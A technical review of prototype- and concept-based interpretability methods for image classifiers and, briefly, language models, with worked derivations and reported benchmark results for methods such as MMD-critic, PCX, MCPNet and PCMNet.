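Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. People tend to over-generalise from typical examples, so the paper's method, MMD-critic, also picks *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

Jitkrittum (2017) sets out the formulas in slides on the paper. To find *m* prototypes among *n* examples, the method looks for the set *S* that maximises

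(2/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (1/*m*²) Σⱼ Σₗ *k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₗ),

where *k* is a measure of similarity, *i* runs over all the examples, and *j* and *l* run over the prototypes. The first part rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble one another. For the criticisms, the method computes

*w*(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to all examples) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes)

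and picks examples for which *w* is far from zero. An extra term keeps the criticisms different from one another.

In a hypothetical set of 100 zebra photographs, 60 show the zebra in full view, 30 show it with hidden feet, and 10 are silhouettes without visible stripes. Here *k* is 1 for two photographs with the same concept vector and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two zebras in full view and one with hidden feet, which score 0.44, compared with 0.33 for one prototype of each kind. The value of *w* is about −0.07 for full views, −0.03 for hidden feet and 0.10 for silhouettes, so a silhouette becomes the first criticism.

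Bien and Tibshirani's method would choose one prototype of each kind, because a second full view would cover nothing new. It would leave out the silhouettes only if too many horses had the same concept vector. MMD-critic chooses prototypes to match the proportions in the data, so it leaves rare cases to the criticisms.

There is little evidence that criticisms help people. In a pilot study, participants assigned pictures to one of six groups, such as breeds or species of fox. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone and 55 per cent with randomly chosen pictures. The paper lists four participants, and Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's slides list three, so chance could easily account for the difference in accuracy.

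A larger test in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) did not confirm that adding criticisms to prototypes helps people. They scored 53.2 per cent with MMD-critic's prototypes alone and 50.6 per cent with its prototypes and criticisms. When the selection depended on how easily small changes to an image altered a classifier's decision, adding criticisms raised the score from 55.0 to 57.1 per cent. Each figure has a reported spread of about 3.2 points, so neither difference is clear.

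All of these tests used pictures, and viewers had to work out for themselves what made a criticism unusual. A criticism of a concept prototype would be easier to understand, because the concepts on which it differs from the prototype have names.

### A real case and the features that matter

A real example also has features that are irrelevant to its class. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) therefore pairs each prototype with a list of the features that matter. The model sorts examples into clusters without class labels and uses one real example as the prototype of each cluster. In a collection of recipes, one cluster's prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe", and its important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

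The model assumes that members of a cluster mostly copy the prototype's important features. For each feature, the possible values start with these weights:

- λ(1 + *c*) for the prototype's own value, if the feature is important;
- λ for every other value, and for all values if the feature is unimportant.

In the digit experiments, λ was 1 and *c* was 50. With those settings, a cluster member would match the prototype on a yes-or-no feature with an average probability of 51/52, or about 98 per cent, if the feature is important, and 50 per cent if it isn't. The model learns the clusters, prototypes and important features together by repeatedly resampling each given the others.

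With yes-or-no features, this gives the same three roles as a Memory Reasoner rule. An important feature is positive if the prototype has it and negative if the prototype lacks it, and an unimportant feature is irrelevant. Kim, Rudin and Shah found something like a negative role in their digits. Their model can mark the blank area to the left of a 7 as important, because a 9 would have part of its loop there.

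A feature counts as important when the members of a cluster share it, even if it doesn't distinguish them from other clusters. Early in training, for example, the model marked blank pixels near the borders as important, although most digits have them.

In a test with 384 questions, 24 people matched recipes to clusters. They were right 85.9 per cent of the time when each cluster was represented by its prototype's ingredients. They were right 71.3 per cent of the time when it was represented by an equally long list of its top ingredients according to *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a standard method that describes clusters by probabilities.

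The participants did not see which ingredients were important, so the study supports using real cases but doesn't test pairing those cases with important features. It also gives some reason for caution about learned concept lists, because their entries, like the top ingredients, may each be likely but never all occur together in a real example.

The Bayesian Case Model needs a second classifier to predict classes from the mix of clusters that each example belongs to. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) presents a later case-based model for health data, which generally predicted better than this two-step method in the paper's own comparison.

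### The regularisation term in the Memory Reasoner

Debot and colleagues build representativeness into training with a *regularisation term*. Let *P*, *N* and *I* be the probabilities, adding up to 1, that a rule gives a concept's positive, negative and irrelevant roles during training. If the true answer for an image is yes, each concept contributes these factors to the objective:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
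|---|---|---|
| Accuracy term | *I* + *P* | *I* + *N* |
| Regularisation term | *I*/2 + *P* | *I*/2 + *N* |

The accuracy term is the probability that the image satisfies the rule, and the regularisation term measures how well the rule would reproduce the image's concepts. Each term is a product of one factor per concept, and training aims to maximise both. In the regularisation term, a concept with an irrelevant role contributes a factor of one half, the same as a random guess.

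In an appendix, Debot and colleagues work out the best roles for a single concept in three situations:

| Concept in the images that select the rule | Accuracy term alone | Regularisation term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | Any mix of positive and irrelevant | Positive | Positive |
| Always absent | Any mix of negative and irrelevant | Negative | Negative |
| Present in one image, absent in another | Irrelevant | Any mix with *P* = *N* | Irrelevant |

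If every zebra sent to a rule has stripes, the accuracy factor is *I* + *P*, which equals 1 whenever *N* is 0. The accuracy term is therefore just as high if the rule ignores stripes. On its own, this term would allow a rule that ignores every concept and so always holds. The regularisation term prevents this because *I*/2 + *P* reaches 1 only when the concept is fully positive.

The regularisation term alone is unreliable when the images conflict. With one image of each kind, its value is (*I*/2 + *P*)(*I*/2 + *N*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 whenever *P* equals *N*. A fully irrelevant concept meets this condition, but so does one that is half positive and half negative, which would leave a rule that one of the two images does not satisfy. The accuracy term, (*I* + *P*)(*I* + *N*), reaches its maximum only when the concept is fully irrelevant.

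The regularisation term applies only when the true answer is yes, because the model has to select a rule that fails in order to answer no. If the question is "is this a zebra?" and the photograph shows a tiger, a rule that described the tiger well, with stripes, orange fur and paws, would hold, and the model would wrongly answer yes.

As a result, only the explanation for a positive answer contains a prototype of the image. The explanation for a negative answer is a rule that doesn't fit the image and may have little in common with it. Debot and colleagues leave explanations for negative answers to future work. If the model also answers the question "is this a tiger?", the tiger can have a representative rule for that question.

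### How many exceptions a rule tolerates

The appendix covers complete agreement and an even split, but real images mostly fall in between. This report's own calculation, which follows, uses Debot and colleagues' final objective, which raises the accuracy term to the power β. It assumes that the selector always sends the same positive images, and no negative ones, to a rule. Of these images, *n*₁ have the concept and a smaller number, *n*₀, lack it.

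The best value of *N* is then 0. Moving equal amounts from *P* and *N* to *I* leaves the regularisation term unchanged and raises the accuracy term, so at least one of them must be 0, and the majority of images favour *P*. With *P* = 1 − *I*, the logarithm of the objective is, apart from a constant,

*n*₁ log(1 − *I*/2) + *n*₀(1 + β) log *I*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on "irrelevant":

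*I* = 2*a*/(*n*₁ + *a*), where *a* = *n*₀(1 + β),

with a cap at 1. The concept drops out of the finished rule when *I* is above one half, since irrelevant is then its most likely role. That happens when

*n*₀/*n*₁ > 1/(3(1 + β)).

Suppose β is 1 and the selector sends 100 zebra photographs to a rule. If 14 of them have hidden hooves, *I* is 56/114, or 0.49, and the rule still requires hooves. With 15, *I* is 60/115, or 0.52, and hooves become irrelevant. For the values of β that Debot and colleagues used, the limits are:

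| Dataset | β | Exceptions tolerated | Share of the rule's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | 0.1 | 1 per 3.3 matching images | 23% |
| Coloured digits | 1 | 1 per 6 | 14% |
| Birds | 3 | 1 per 12 | 7.7% |
| Reviews | 4 | 1 per 15 | 6.3% |
| Faces | 30 | 1 per 93 | 1.1% |

The coloured digits fit this pattern. Debot and colleagues coloured each digit red or green at random, so about half of the images of any digit lack a given colour, which is far above the limit. In every run, the model learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even.

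They also point out that a larger β makes inaccurately predicted concepts more likely to become irrelevant. According to the formula, for the face images, a concept stays in a rule only if about 99 per cent of the rule's images have the same value for it.

Exceptions tolerated when a rule is formed can become errors when it is applied. For example, a rule that requires hooves rejects every zebra whose hooves the model doesn't detect. This may be why every usable rule for "male" in the face model excludes baldness. If the concept predictor marks very few men as bald, "not bald" describes almost all the images each rule is based on, and the bald men are the exceptions.

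The limit also applies to each concept separately, so exceptions can add up. If a bird rule has ten positive concepts, each missing from a different 5 per cent of the images, all ten stay in the rule because 5 per cent is below the limit of 7.7 per cent. The rule then rejects half the images it is meant to describe, even though each concept is typical of them.

In real training, the selector can adapt, for example by sending the exceptions to another rule. Negative images would also push towards keeping concepts, because the rule has to fail for them. The formula shows what the objective favours without these two effects, so a trained model's rules may differ.

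### What the distance classifier puts in its lists

The same kind of calculation, also original to this report, shows what Zhang and colleagues' training objective favours. It assumes hard concepts and classes of equal size. Let *f* be the share of a class's images that have a concept, *g* the average share in the other classes, *L* the number of classes and λₛ the weight of the sparsity penalty.

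Changing the prototype's entry for the concept from 0 to 1 brings the prototype closer by 1 to every image that has the concept and moves it away by 1 from every image that lacks it. The average distance changes by 1 − 2*f* for the class's own images and by 1 − 2*g* for the others. The training objective subtracts the second from the first, and each class makes up 1/*L* of the data. With the sparsity penalty, the total change is

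λₛ − 2(*f* − *g*)/*L*.

The binarisation penalty is 0 for both values, so it makes no difference here. Since training minimises the objective, an entry of 1 is better when

*f* − *g* > λₛ*L*/2.

A prototype's entry for a concept depends on how much more common the concept is in the class than elsewhere, not on how common it is in the class. If 90 per cent of the class and 95 per cent of the others have a concept, the best entry is 0, and the finished prototype marks the concept as unwanted. With a weak sparsity penalty, a concept found in 10 per cent of the class and 2 per cent of the others gets a 1.

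The prototypes therefore discriminate between classes but are not necessarily typical of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the concepts marked 1 as those expected in a typical example of the class, but the calculation shows that this can be wrong. The majority vote that Koh and colleagues used for their bird labels produces concepts that are typical but not necessarily discriminating, because it ignores how common a concept is in other species.

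This also affects the distances. In the case of 90 and 95 per cent, a typical member has the unwanted concept, which adds 1 to its distance, while nothing is added for an unusual member without it. The distance that Zhang and colleagues use to measure uncertainty can therefore be larger for the more typical image.

"Discriminating" here means different from the average of all other classes, and with 200 bird species, one close relative hardly affects that average. If a black throat occurs in 90 per cent of one species, 30 per cent of its closest relative and 2 per cent of every other species, both prototypes can get a 1 for it, so the entry doesn't help separate the two species that are hardest to tell apart. If this happens for every concept, their prototypes will be identical.

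The required margin also grows with the number of classes. At a λₛ of 0.001, it is half a percentage point for 10 classes and 10 points for 200 classes. For soft concepts, the same formula compares finished lists if *f* and *g* are average activations. However, the entries take fractional values during training, which may not end at the best list.

### Subtypes, rare members and correlated concepts

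One prototype may not be enough for a class with two subtypes. For example, half of the members might have stripes but no spots, and the other half spots but no stripes, with both patterns rare in other classes. The distance classifier would give both concepts a 1, so the prototype would describe an animal with stripes and spots, although no member has both.

A single Memory Reasoner rule would treat both patterns as irrelevant, so it would fit every member but contain no information about the pattern. With one rule for each subtype, the regularisation factor for the two concepts rises from ½ × ½ = ¼ to 1 for each image, so training rewards the split if the selector can tell the subtypes apart.

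More prototypes give the reader more to examine, and in the extreme every training image becomes its own prototype. Methods differ in how they set the number. The user chooses a maximum for the Memory Reasoner and a fixed number for k-means. Bien and Tibshirani's method uses a fixed radius, so more varied classes get more prototypes. *SPOT*, a later selection method, also learns a weight for each prototype's importance in representing the data. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (2024) finds prototypes inside a trained network and can give each class several by using a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

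Adding prototypes helps only if the classifier uses them. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) reports that the classifiers in recent models might never use most of their prototypes.

Rare members of a class are harder to represent. Suppose the concept predictor finds no stripes on 5 per cent of zebras. With one rule and a β of 3, "striped" stays in the rule, and the rule rejects those zebras. With a β of 30, "striped" drops out, so the rule accepts them but loses the feature that best separates zebras from horses. A second rule for zebras without visible stripes would cover them, but it would also fit most horses, and the selector would have to tell the two apart. Presenting these zebras as criticisms keeps the main prototype simple and shows people where it fails, but doesn't help classify them correctly.

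Both calculations treat each concept separately, so they can misrepresent a class whose concepts are correlated. For example, a class might have three equally common types of member, each with a different pair of the same three concepts. Each concept then occurs in two-thirds of the class. If all three are rare elsewhere, the distance classifier marks all three as expected, although no member has more than two. A single Memory Reasoner rule would mark all three as irrelevant, because for each concept one image in three is an exception, and the limit is below one in four for every β in the table.

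Using a real example as a prototype avoids impossible combinations of features. Kim, Rudin and Shah give this as an advantage of their model over latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats features as independent and could easily generate a face whose eyes and nose overlap. Their model is unlikely to generate such a face because it tends to copy the important features from one prototype.

Distances are also distorted when several concepts measure nearly the same thing. Black wings, a black back and a black tail often occur together, so a distance computed over all three counts much of the same evidence three times. If poor lighting makes a brown bird look black, all three activations may be wrong at once.

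### Class weights and k-means centres

Ordinary networks also have something like a prototype for each class, and it too separates classes better than it describes them. The last layer of a standard image classifier stores one weight vector per class and scores each class by taking the dot product of its vector with the image's *embedding*, the list of unnamed numbers that the earlier layers produce. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove that such a network is formally a prototype model whose prototypes are these weight vectors.

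They then measured how well the vectors represent the images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared them with k-means centres, which they computed for each class after training. The first number in each cell is the average similarity to images of the prototype's own class, and the second is the average similarity to all other images:

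| | Birds | STL10 (everyday objects and animals) | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 0.51 / 0.00 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.48 / −0.05 |
| One k-means centre per class | 0.93 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.32 |
| Five k-means centres per class | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.30 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The class weights point only roughly towards the images of their own class, but they separate classes well. On the birds, the gap between the two similarities is 0.51 for the class weights and 0.46 for single k-means centres. Boubekki and Clemmensen explain that training rewards the network for separating classes and doesn't require the weight vectors to lie near the data.

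When five k-means centres per class replaced the last layer and each image was given the class of its nearest centre, accuracy stayed at 99.4 per cent on the digits and fell from 86.1 to 85.6 per cent on STL10 and from 79.1 to 78.6 per cent on the birds. At least in these networks, more typical prototypes could be used with little loss of accuracy.

A k-means centre is an average of its own images, so its similarity to them is bound to be high. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are even higher, but its prototypes are almost as similar to images of other classes, so a high score doesn't show that a prototype distinguishes its class from others. On the digits and the birds, using five centres per class gave lower scores than using one, probably because a centre for one subtype lies further from the other subtypes. The score therefore measures how typical each prototype is, and it can fall when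 a set of prototypes covers the class better.

In Boubekki and Clemmensen's preliminary experiments, giving an ordinary classifier more weight vectors per class did not produce varied prototypes; a single direction came to dominate each class. The k-means centres do better, but the numbers in them are unlabelled, so a person has to interpret each centre by looking at the training images closest to it.

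## Prototypes over concepts discovered inside a trained network

The distance classifier and the Memory Reasoner both need a list of concepts and images labelled with them. An ordinary image classifier is trained without either, yet some of its internal units respond to things people have words for, such as red feathers or water. Several methods build prototypes from these units. This avoids labelling concepts in advance, but someone still has to work out what each unit stands for after training.

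### How Prototypical Concept-based Explanations works

In *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues presented Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method for examining a trained network without replacing its decisions. PCX takes four steps to compare how the network reached a prediction with how it usually predicts that class.

1. Choose a layer and a set of concepts in it. If *a*(*x*) is the list of the layer's activations for image *x*, then *a*(*x*) = *U*ν(*x*), where each column of *U* is a concept direction and ν(*x*) lists how strongly each concept is present. Dreyer and colleagues made the simplest choice and treated each channel, the output of one learned filter, as a concept.
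2. For every training image of a class, compute the *concept relevances*, which measure how much each concept contributed to the network's score for that class.
3. Fit a *Gaussian mixture* to the relevance vectors of each class *k*:

   *p*ₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ 𝒩(ν; μᵢ, *C*ᵢ).

The mixture describes the vectors as a few overlapping clouds. Cloud *i* has a centre μᵢ, a weight λᵢ (its share of the images), and a covariance matrix *C*ᵢ, which describes how widely the relevances vary and which ones rise and fall together. Each centre is a prototype.
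4. For a new image, the method computes the relevances for the predicted class, finds the cloud that fits them best, and subtracts its centre: Δ = ν − μᵢ. A large positive entry in Δ marks an overused concept, and a large negative entry marks an underused one.

The value log *p*ₖ(ν) measures how typical the whole prediction is of its class. In one example, the network correctly recognised a flamingo, but water was more relevant to the prediction, and the colour red less relevant, than in the prototype.

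A prototype here is a typical way for the network to arrive at a class, and a class can have several. If the class "fireboat" has a single prototype, it shows boats spraying water. With two or four prototypes, boats that aren't spraying get their own. Each prototype is an average, so Dreyer and colleagues illustrate it with the nearest training image.

### Why relevance replaces activation

An activation records that a concept is present, even if the network makes no use of it. One simple way to measure use is to multiply each activation by the gradient of the class score:

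ν_c = Σᵤᵥ *A*_cuv · ∂*g*ₖ/∂*A*_cuv,

where *A*_cuv is the activation of channel *c* at position (*u*, *v*) and *g*ₖ is the score for class *k* as a function of the layer's activations. For the zebra in tall grass, with invented numbers and one position per channel:

| | striped | has a mane | grass | has paws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the zebra score | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
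| Relevance | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Share of the total | 75% | 17% | 0% | −8% |

Grass is as active as the stripes, so a prototype made of activations would include it as typical of zebras if most zebra photographs contain it. A prototype made of relevances leaves grass out because this network doesn't use it. If another network did rely on grass, grass would have high relevance and the shortcut would be visible in the prototype.

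For most experiments, Dreyer and colleagues used a related method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the class score and works back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance *R*ⱼ among the units that feed it:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ)) · *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, *z*ⱼ is the sum of such contributions, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. In many standard networks the result is close to activation times gradient. When they plotted images from eight ImageNet classes of cats, relevances separated the classes more cleanly than activations did, and relevances also did better on four of their five quality measures.

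Relevance also loses some information, because a concept with an activation of 0 gets a relevance of 0 even when its absence matters. A low value can therefore mean either that the concept was missing or that the network did not use it. A prototype of this kind has no equivalent of the Memory Reasoner's negative role.

The last row of the table can also mislead. PCX divides relevances by the sum of their absolute values so that people can read them as percentages. Suppose red, feathers and water contribute 4, 4 and 2 to a flamingo prediction, which makes their shares 40, 40 and 20 per cent. If a second photograph has more water and the water's contribution rises to 10, the shares become 22, 22 and 56 per cent. Red now appears underused, although its contribution is still 4.

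### Watermarks, cats and blur

The most relevant concept in the prototype for the ImageNet class "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. The network had learned to use the watermark as evidence of a cardboard box, a feature that people would not think to include if they listed a box's properties by hand.

Dreyer and colleagues then looked at the training images furthest from the prototype and found a group that showed cats sitting in cartons. In these images, cat features raised the network's score for "carton". When they allowed eight prototypes, one of them represented this group.

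The likelihood score alone would not have revealed the watermark, because the network routinely relies on the watermark for this class. Low likelihood identifies unusual predictions, but a shortcut that the network uses all the time becomes part of the prototype. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before trusting the score.

The same inspection turned up mistakes in the data. One prototype for "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, consisted of images of tigers, and some prototypes for railway passenger cars showed buses and ordinary cars. Prototypes for "white wolf" and "tennis ball" relied on fences and dogs. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, relied on military uniforms because automatic cropping had cut the heads and helmets out of some training images.

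Unusual predictions can be correct. One network correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the prediction had a low likelihood because the fence concept was overused and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. Another network correctly labelled a sleeping tiger cat, although the closest prototype was a tiger prototype. Stripes mattered to both the prediction and the prototype, but the concept for cats' eyes and heads was underused because the cat's eyes were closed.

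### Detecting images that don't belong

A network trained on birds will classify even a photograph of a living room as a bird species. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether a low likelihood identifies such images. They trained three networks on the bird photographs and three on CIFAR-10, used three existing ImageNet networks, and then mixed in images from unrelated datasets.

Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random foreign image gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the averages, in per cent:

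| | Birds | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top class | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy (combines all class scores) | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis (distance from class averages of activations) | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, straight-line distance to the prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, Gaussian likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX was clearly best on the birds, and Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. The 17-point gap between PCX and the Mahalanobis method on the birds depends heavily on one set of foreign images, the LSUN scenes. The Mahalanobis method scored 16.9 per cent there with one network, so it usually rated the scenes as more ordinary than the birds. Without LSUN, PCX averages 97.4 per cent and the Mahalanobis method 91.7 per cent.

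The Mahalanobis method also describes each class by a Gaussian, but one fitted to activations rather than relevances. PCX used only one prototype per class in these tests, so its advantage probably comes from using relevances, not from splitting each class into several strategies.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unstable when there is little data. Each bird species has about 30 training images, while a full covariance matrix for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks, has 131,328 separate entries because the layer has 512 channels. Using the covariance improved on plain distance by only 0.9 points on the birds, but by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class.

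People can investigate this detector's mistakes, which is an advantage over the other detectors. For example, it accepted one blurry LSUN image as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because a concept for blur was highly relevant to both the image and the prototype. Many of the training photographs of ties had poor resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

### MCPNet: classifying by a profile of concepts

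PCX only describes a network's decisions, whereas *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) uses discovered concepts to make them. It omits the usual final layer and assigns each image to the class whose average concept profile is closest to the image's own.

The concepts come from four layers of the network, because early layers tend to respond to colours and textures and later ones to parts of objects. The model divides each layer's channels into groups, usually of 32, and each group represents one concept. In ResNet-50, this gives 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts in the four layers, or 120 in total.

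For each group, the model collects the activations at every position in every training image and uses a weighted form of principal component analysis to find the direction along which they mainly lie. Wang and colleagues call this direction a "concept prototype". Here it is called a concept direction, and "concept prototype" means the average profile of a class.

To score a concept in a new image, the model measures the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations at each position, keeps the highest value, and rescales it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The 120 scores form the image's profile *D*. The predicted class is

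the *c* for which *J*(*D*, *D*ᶜ) is smallest,

where *D*ᶜ is the average profile of class *c* in the training data. *J* is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With *M* as the average of *P* and *Q*, it is

*J*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

Two penalties shape the network during training. One reduces the similarity between groups of channels in the same layer, so that they don't all learn the same concept. The other is

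*J*(*D*, *D*ʸ) + Σ_c≠y max(*m* − *J*(*D*, *D*ᶜ), 0),

where *y* is the image's true class. It pulls each image towards its own class's average and pushes it away from any other average closer than a margin *m*. The averages are updated after each pass through the data.

In MCPNet, a class's prototype is always an average, so it describes the class as a whole, and training changes the concepts until the averages for different classes are far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues' classifier instead keeps its concept scores fixed and learns lists that separate the classes.

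Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network of the same type (all figures in per cent):

| | 50 kinds of animal (AWA2) | 101 kinds of object (Caltech101) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.92 | 94.21 | 77.94 |
| ResNet-50, MCPNet | 93.92 | 93.88 | 80.15 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, ordinary | 96.55 | 96.56 | 84.55 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, MCPNet | 95.61 | 95.95 | 83.45 |

In these runs, MCPNet beat several part-prototype models on the bird dataset by wide margins, but its lead depended on how the networks were pretrained. When ResNet-50 was pretrained on a large collection of nature photographs, MCPNet reached 86.28 per cent accuracy, below the best part-prototype model's 87.63 per cent.

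The profiles worked well for animals that were not in the training data. MCPNet averaged the profiles of five photographs of each new animal, then matched each remaining photograph to the animal with the nearest average. It identified 73.79 per cent of them correctly, compared with 60.55 per cent for an ordinarily trained network using the same rule.

The penalty for similar groups slightly lowered accuracy. Without it, MCPNet reached 94.21 per cent on the everyday objects instead of 93.88, but several concepts were duplicates, such as two that responded to edges. Even with the penalty, some concepts on the animal photographs had no visible content. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network needed fewer concepts than it was given.

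### PCMNet: concepts from recurring parts

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) start from parts of objects, such as a car's lights, and treat the variants of each part, such as round and rectangular lights, as concepts. Their model, PCMNet, finds the parts and the concepts without labels for either.

The model first assigns every position in the image to one of *K* parts or to a remainder, using scores that add up to 1, and averages the activations within each part. A training penalty keeps each part's features within a set distance of a common centre and keeps the centres of different parts well apart. The model then takes one class and one part at a time, such as the lights of all Dodge Durangos, and groups the features with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing the number of clusters in advance. The centre of each cluster becomes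 a concept.

A concept's activation is the cosine similarity between its centre and the matching part of the new image. The class scores are

*o* = *W*₁ᵀ*z* + *W*₂ᵀ*g* + *b*,

where *z* lists the concept activations and *b* is a list of constants. Training pushes most of the weights in *W*₁ to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts. The vector *g* describes the remainder of the image, outside the parts, and has no concepts attached to it. It is a side channel, which Alehdaghi and colleagues include to keep useful evidence that isn't shared between images.

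The closest thing PCMNet has to a class prototype is the short list of concepts with large weights for that class. PCMNet does not compare an image to a single template.

PCMNet reached 90.15 per cent accuracy on 196 models of car and 85.1 per cent on the birds. ProtoViT, a part-prototype model built on a newer type of network, was slightly more accurate on both, with 91.84 and 85.3 per cent. The paper also lists MCPNet at 80.15 per cent on the cars, but Wang and colleagues report the same figure for birds, so it may be a copying error.

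Alehdaghi and colleagues measured faithfulness as the drop in performance after removing the three concepts most important to each prediction, so a larger drop is better. On the cars, the drop was 67.4 per cent for PCMNet and 5.4 per cent for a version without the penalty or the clustering. This suggests that much of the decision depends on the concepts, despite the side channel. PCMNet was also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the part-prototype models in the comparison when a rectangle covered 30 per cent of the image around the most active concept.

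The drawback is a very long list of concepts. The car model had 3,092, or about 16 per class. Merging similar concepts shortened the list to 1,657 but lowered accuracy to 86.2 per cent, and with 454 concepts accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent.

### Putting names to the concepts

None of these concepts comes with a name. In a PCX prototype, channel 206 might provide 12 per cent of the relevance for a class, but nobody can check this as a rule until a person has looked at images that strongly involve the channel and decided that it stands for, say, blur.

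Wang and colleagues show the five images with the strongest response to each concept and highlight the matching regions. PCX shows images in which the concept was most relevant and masks everything in them except the concept. PCX users don't have to interpret all 512 channels, because a few usually dominate each prototype. Dreyer and colleagues displayed the top two for each prototype.

The name given to a channel affects how readers interpret a prototype. One channel that contributes to the "carton" class responds to spider webs and other thin lines. Dreyer and colleagues think that the writing on the boxes or the watermark probably activates it. Naming the channel "spider web" would make the prototype seem to show that cartons have cobwebs. "Thin lines" is a safer name, but it leaves unclear whether the network relies on the writing or on the watermark, which isn't part of the box.

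People have to name discovered concepts after training, but this is often less work than labelling thousands of images beforehand, since there are usually a few hundred concepts at most. PCMNet's list is an exception. Discovering concepts can also uncover evidence that nobody expected, but people can't decide in advance which concepts the prototype will use.

### Language models

No published system for language models seems to do everything PCX does for images, but work from 2025 and 2026 together does most of it.

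The most readable rules are in *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a system that monitors a language model's activations for signs of misuse. People chose its 23 concepts in advance, including "threaten", "build trust" and "taxation". For each concept, Rozenfeld and colleagues generated a few hundred example sentences, told the language model to think about the concept while rewriting them, and trained a small network to recognise the resulting activations. A concept counts as present if it appears anywhere in a chosen stretch of the conversation, usually all of it.

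A rule then combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The one for tax scams is "threaten and taxation". The one for phishing is

create content and (tell someone to click, or tell someone to provide something, or personal information).

On nine kinds of misuse, the rules had an average AUC of 99 per cent with Mistral-7B, a small open model, compared with 97 per cent for a classifier trained directly on them. The rules raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar subjects. However, GPT-4.1 generated both the training sentences and these test conversations, which may have made the task easier. In one collection of ordinary chats, 8.8 per cent set off an alarm. One possible reason is that ordinary requests, such as for help with a CV, can involve creating content and personal information, which are both part of the phishing rule.

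Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, build templates from discovered concepts instead. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. They group the feature vectors of safe text with k-means and score new text by its distance from the nearest centre μ:

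*s*(*x*) = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ |*z*ⱼ − μⱼ|,

where *z*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, and *m*ⱼ is 1 for the features that are active most often and 0 for the rest. This is the Manhattan distance that Zhang and colleagues use, with most features marked as irrelevant.

The average AUC was 90.4 per cent on five models with at least 8 billion parameters, about the same as the 90.3 per cent for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations. The features therefore barely improved detection over that simpler method, and because nobody named the features, the centres don't work as rules. The method also confused unfamiliar text with unsafe text. When the tests included new kinds of harmless text, AUC ranged from 27 to 75 per cent across six models, and raising it above 96 per cent required a small set of labelled examples.

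*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses an idea similar to PCX's, grouping examples by the reasons for a prediction. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a model that can do a task by itself, by averaging over many examples. Rai and colleagues showed that this average can blend different mechanisms. A circuit found from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box worked for both tasks, but the circuit for either task alone failed on the other. They therefore cluster the examples first, by how much each internal connection contributed rather than by concepts, and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

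Other work on language models uses prototypes whose coordinates are not concepts. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) compares text with the average activations of each class. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters that predict each next word from a few prototypes plus a remainder. Another language model names these prototypes afterwards, using the words they make more likely and the training text nearest to them, but it does not name their individual coordinates.

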